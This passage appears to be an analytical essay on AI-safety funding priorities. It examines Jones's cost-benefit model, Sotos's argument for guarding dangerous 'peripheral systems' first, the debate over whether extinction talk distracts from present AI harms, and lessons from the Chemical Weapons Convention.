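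A catastrophe that killed a billion people would leave about seven billion alive, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent all future lives. Some philosophers consider the loss of those future lives the worst thing about extinction. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then, on average, save 8,000 living people and allow a million future people to exist. Preventing 1,000 deaths from known causes looks trivial in comparison. Those 1,000 people would have descendants too, but populations usually recover from small losses, so their deaths would usually have little effect on how many people live later.

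Many people reject this way of counting. They think that we have duties to people who are alive or who will be born whatever we do, but that a person who is never conceived has lost nothing. On their view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill eight billion people.

Another objection is practical. With a trillion future lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth as much as saving 1,000 people for certain, but nobody can tell a cut that small from no cut. Almost any project that claims to reduce extinction risk would then take priority over almost any hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that infinite values tend to produce absurd results in a cost-benefit analysis.

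The case for spending heavily on AI safety doesn't depend on counting future people, however. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. He points out that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 per cent.

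In the main version of his model, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the figure is 8.3 per cent. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's account of the paper, gives 29.5 per cent for people who also value their children and grandchildren.

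The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones tries a wide range of values and accepts that the right amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and spending does little. Even with his main assumptions about effectiveness, his equation gives zero for any risk below about 0.24 per cent a decade. The skilled forecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade, so people who accept it and care only about themselves should spend nothing. The AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent a decade, for which the equation gives roughly 5 per cent of GDP, or more than a trillion dollars a year in the United States.

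### What people spend now

Actual spending on AI safety is far below a trillion dollars. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, the main charitable funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was expected to provide more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because the funders give to one another. The digest also leaves out spending by governments and AI companies.

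AI safety is neglected compared with airport security, but not compared with the control of chemical weapons. The Transportation Security Administration, which searches American air passengers for knives and bombs, costs more than $10 billion a year, at least five times as much as is spent on AI safety. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the worldwide ban on poison gas, has a budget of about €80 million, around a twentieth of AI safety spending.

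AI safety is also becoming less neglected. If tractability stays the same, the tripling of funding from 2025 to 2026 means the next dollar does roughly a third as much good as it did in 2025. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, asks how much new money the field could use well, and cites an estimate that philanthropists may soon be able to spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If even a tenth of that went to AI safety, neglect would be a much weaker reason to fund it.

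Claim 4 also assumes that money for AI safety would otherwise go to known dangers, which need not be true. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school about Jones's work, describes taking the money from the race to build more powerful AI. Doing so would not reduce funding for work to prevent massacres.

### Guarding the weapons first

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, defends a version of claim 4 that doesn't rely on counting past deaths. His paper *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) distinguishes a *central system*, which makes decisions, from the *peripheral systems* through which it affects the world. Nuclear weapons, laboratories and armies are peripheral systems, and so are words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution.

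A superintelligence with no peripheral systems could not hurt anybody. It would be like a conscious patient who can neither move nor speak. But an ordinary mind in charge of a powerful peripheral system can kill on a huge scale. Stalin used the Soviet security services to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos points out that he could not have done this from Switzerland, where he would not have had those services under his command.

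The other part of his argument is about timing. A new superintelligence would at first have only the peripheral systems that people had already built. People can misuse those systems today, with help from what Sotos calls *savants*, programs that far outperform humans at one or a few tasks. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks malicious people with savants would create such a plague first, because a machine can't excel at everything until some machine excels at biology. He therefore wants to fund control of the most dangerous peripheral systems first, especially biotechnology.

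He also argues that guarding these systems can help even against a superintelligence. A brilliant plan may still require billions of doses of a virus or transmitters all over the world, and these would take time to produce, giving people some time to notice and respond.

### Sotos's model

To compare the risks, Sotos supposes that *N* people or machines are each able to end civilisation. They act independently, and each has the same chance *P* of doing it in any year. The probability that civilisation survives for *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Setting this to one half gives the median lifespan of civilisation, *L*, in years:

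*L* = ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.693 / (*NP*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the approximation works when *P* is small. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation's median lifespan is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years.

A superintelligence with the same *P* as a biologist raises *N* by one. The median lifespan then falls by

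Δ*L* ≈ 0.693 / (*N*(*N* + 1)*P*)

By Sotos's result, the time lost is inversely proportional to the square of the number of people who could already end civilisation. Adding the machine to 3,000 biologists takes away 28 days, and adding it to 30,000 takes away less than seven hours.

Sotos knows that a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a biologist. He counts an entity with *k* times the usual chance as *k* ordinary entities, which is accurate enough if no entity's yearly chance exceeds about 10 per cent. A machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist therefore counts as 100 more biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event".

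### What happens when the assumptions change

The table applies his rule to several cases, with *P* set at one in a million for each person. A machine 50,000 times as dangerous as one person has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year.

| People able to end civilisation | Danger from the machine, relative to one person | Median lifespan without it | Median lifespan with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
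| 3,000 | 1 | 231 years | 231 years | 28 days |
| 3,000 | 100 | 231 years | 224 years | 7.5 years |
| 3,000 | 50,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 218 years |
| 30,000 | 1 | 23 years | 23 years | Under 7 hours |
| 30,000 | 50,000 | 23 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 180,000 | 50,000 | 3.9 years | 3 years | 10 months |

The inverse-square result holds only while the machine adds little to the existing danger. Sotos considers the machine with the 5 per cent yearly chance, but notes only that it is equivalent to another 50,000 dangerous people, and that that many people are likely to gain the ability sooner. He doesn't calculate that it would cut the median lifespan in his first example from 231 years to 13.

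Even when the result holds, it depends on measuring the loss in years. A machine with a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation adds almost exactly one in a million to the yearly risk, whether there are 3,000 biologists or 30,000. The loss in years is smaller with 30,000 only because civilisation was already expected to end sooner.

In the model, reducing either danger makes it more valuable to reduce the other. Suppose governments follow Sotos's advice and reduce the number of dangerous people from 30,000 to 3,000. The most dangerous machine in the table would then shorten the median lifespan by 218 years instead of 14, so preventing it would be far more valuable. Similarly, reducing the number of dangerous people adds about 208 years to the median lifespan without the machine, but only about 4 years with it. The model is therefore a better argument for working on both dangers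 than for leaving one until later.

The value of *P* matters just as much, and Sotos simply picked it. He thinks one in a million is probably too low. As a rough count of capable people, he uses the 180,000 who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. With *P* at one in a million, that gives civilisation a median lifespan of under four years. If that were right, civilisation would have had only about a one in seven chance of lasting from the start of 2016 to now. Its survival is mild evidence that he has overestimated either the number of capable people or the chance that each of them will do it. If *P* is one in a billion, 3,000 biologists give civilisation a median lifespan of 231,000 years, and a machine with even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of ending it would be by far the larger danger.

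The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An AI that helped people make weapons would raise *N*, and one that designed vaccines quickly might lower everybody's *P*. Jones says in slides from August 2025 that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. If AI made something equally destructive common, like the easy bomb in Bostrom's example, a count of dangerous people would not show that AI was the cause.

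Finally, Sotos includes words among the peripheral systems, which makes his remedy harder to apply than it looks. Governments can lock up a virus, but they can't control everything people might do because a machine persuaded or paid them. His advice works best for equipment that is scarce and easy to recognise.

### The Distraction Argument

Sotos also thinks concern about superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from nearer dangers. Critics of AI companies often make a similar complaint, though they usually have in mind biased software, false information and the loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

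Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the complaint as the Distraction Argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Together, the premises imply that talk of existential risk is a distraction from that harm.

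They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, and they tended to play down dangers, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

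Their answer to the second premise is less convincing. They argue that giving more attention and resources to one cause does not always leave less for another. This may be true of attention, but grant money spent on one cause cannot be spent on another. They concede that some trade-offs are likely, since removing biased or abusive material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so their choice of examples is worth checking.

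Budgets are a more direct test than speeches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. About 86 per cent went to work on AI and 7 per cent to work on biological dangers. The money for AI could not also be spent on biology, but Tallinn is chiefly interested in AI, so biology might not have received it anyway.

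### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely and serious those outcomes were.

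The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points.

One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they adjusted for the chance that some would appear true by luck, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

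The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the paper as proof that the distraction claim is false. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes more cautiously says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants saw a few headlines once and answered questions immediately. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also measured worry, but a government with time to pass only one AI law a year could neglect present harms even if its voters' worries never changed.

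Talk of extinction may in any case attract little public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to relate it to. They find that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who wants strict rules for advanced AI might therefore win more support by talking about its present harms.

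### Measures that work against several dangers

Some measures are worth funding whichever side is right about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, by which they mean acting now so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reports of AI accidents and more technical expertise in government. They call most of these "no regret" policies because they would be useful however AI turns out.

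Their list also includes some policies that they would adopt more cautiously. Releasing AI models openly and encouraging competition would spread defensive tools widely, but they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies also has a drawback, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's clearest example of a shared remedy is defence against biological weapons. A terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. These controls would work whether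 or not the terrorist had used AI.

They prefer this to restricting AI, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions delay the spread of AI's abilities by only a few months, they argue, it is urgent to prepare for those abilities to be everywhere. That is a good reason to prepare, but a few months may matter a great deal to a hospital that hasn't yet repaired its software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that delaying a release can help defenders in this way.

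They acknowledge that governments have done so little because resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Extra spending on a promising measure is worth little if the government can't carry it out.

The table gives a rough judgment of how far several measures overlap.

| Measure | People without AI | People using AI | AI out of control |
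|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding dangerous germs, nerve agents and nuclear material | Helps | Helps | Helps if the AI needs them |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Helps | Helps | Helps if the AI needs a supplier |
| Keeping weapons and power grids off public networks | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the AI can persuade staff |
| Research on controlling AI systems | No effect | Helps a little | Helps if it succeeds |
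| Releasing AI models openly | Little effect | Disputed | May make it worse |
| Preventing ethnic massacres | Helps | Helps a little | No effect |

The overlap is large for germs, nerve agents and nuclear weapons, but almost zero for machetes. Screening DNA orders would not have saved anyone in the Rwandan genocide, and peacekeepers who could stop a massacre have no influence over an AI system's goals. A donor who cares most about simple weapons therefore can't rely on AI safety funding to reduce that danger, and has to compare the two kinds of work directly.

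### What treaties did about poison gas

Chemical weapons show what a long effort to control a dangerous technology can achieve. After the Hague agreement of 1899 failed, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries keep making and storing it. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. In the 1980s Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, killing several thousand people in the town of Halabja in 1988.

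The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further. It bans making and owning the weapons as well as using them, and it lets inspectors visit chemical plants. Its 193 member states have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, after spending around $40 billion.

The ban has not stopped every attack. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international inspectors later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. We also can't tell how many lives the convention has saved. Most armies had found gas less useful than explosives, so they gave up little by signing. They would give up much more under a treaty to abolish rifles, which they use every day.

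For AI, the most useful part of the convention is its definition of a chemical weapon. It covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps to harm people, whether or not it appears on a list. If an AI system proposed a new nerve agent, making it as a weapon would already be illegal in nearly every country. But customs officers and suppliers mostly check orders against lists of known chemicals, so they could miss the ingredients for a new agent. Closing that gap would help stop a group like Aum Shinrikyo whether its recipe came from an AI system or one of its own chemists.
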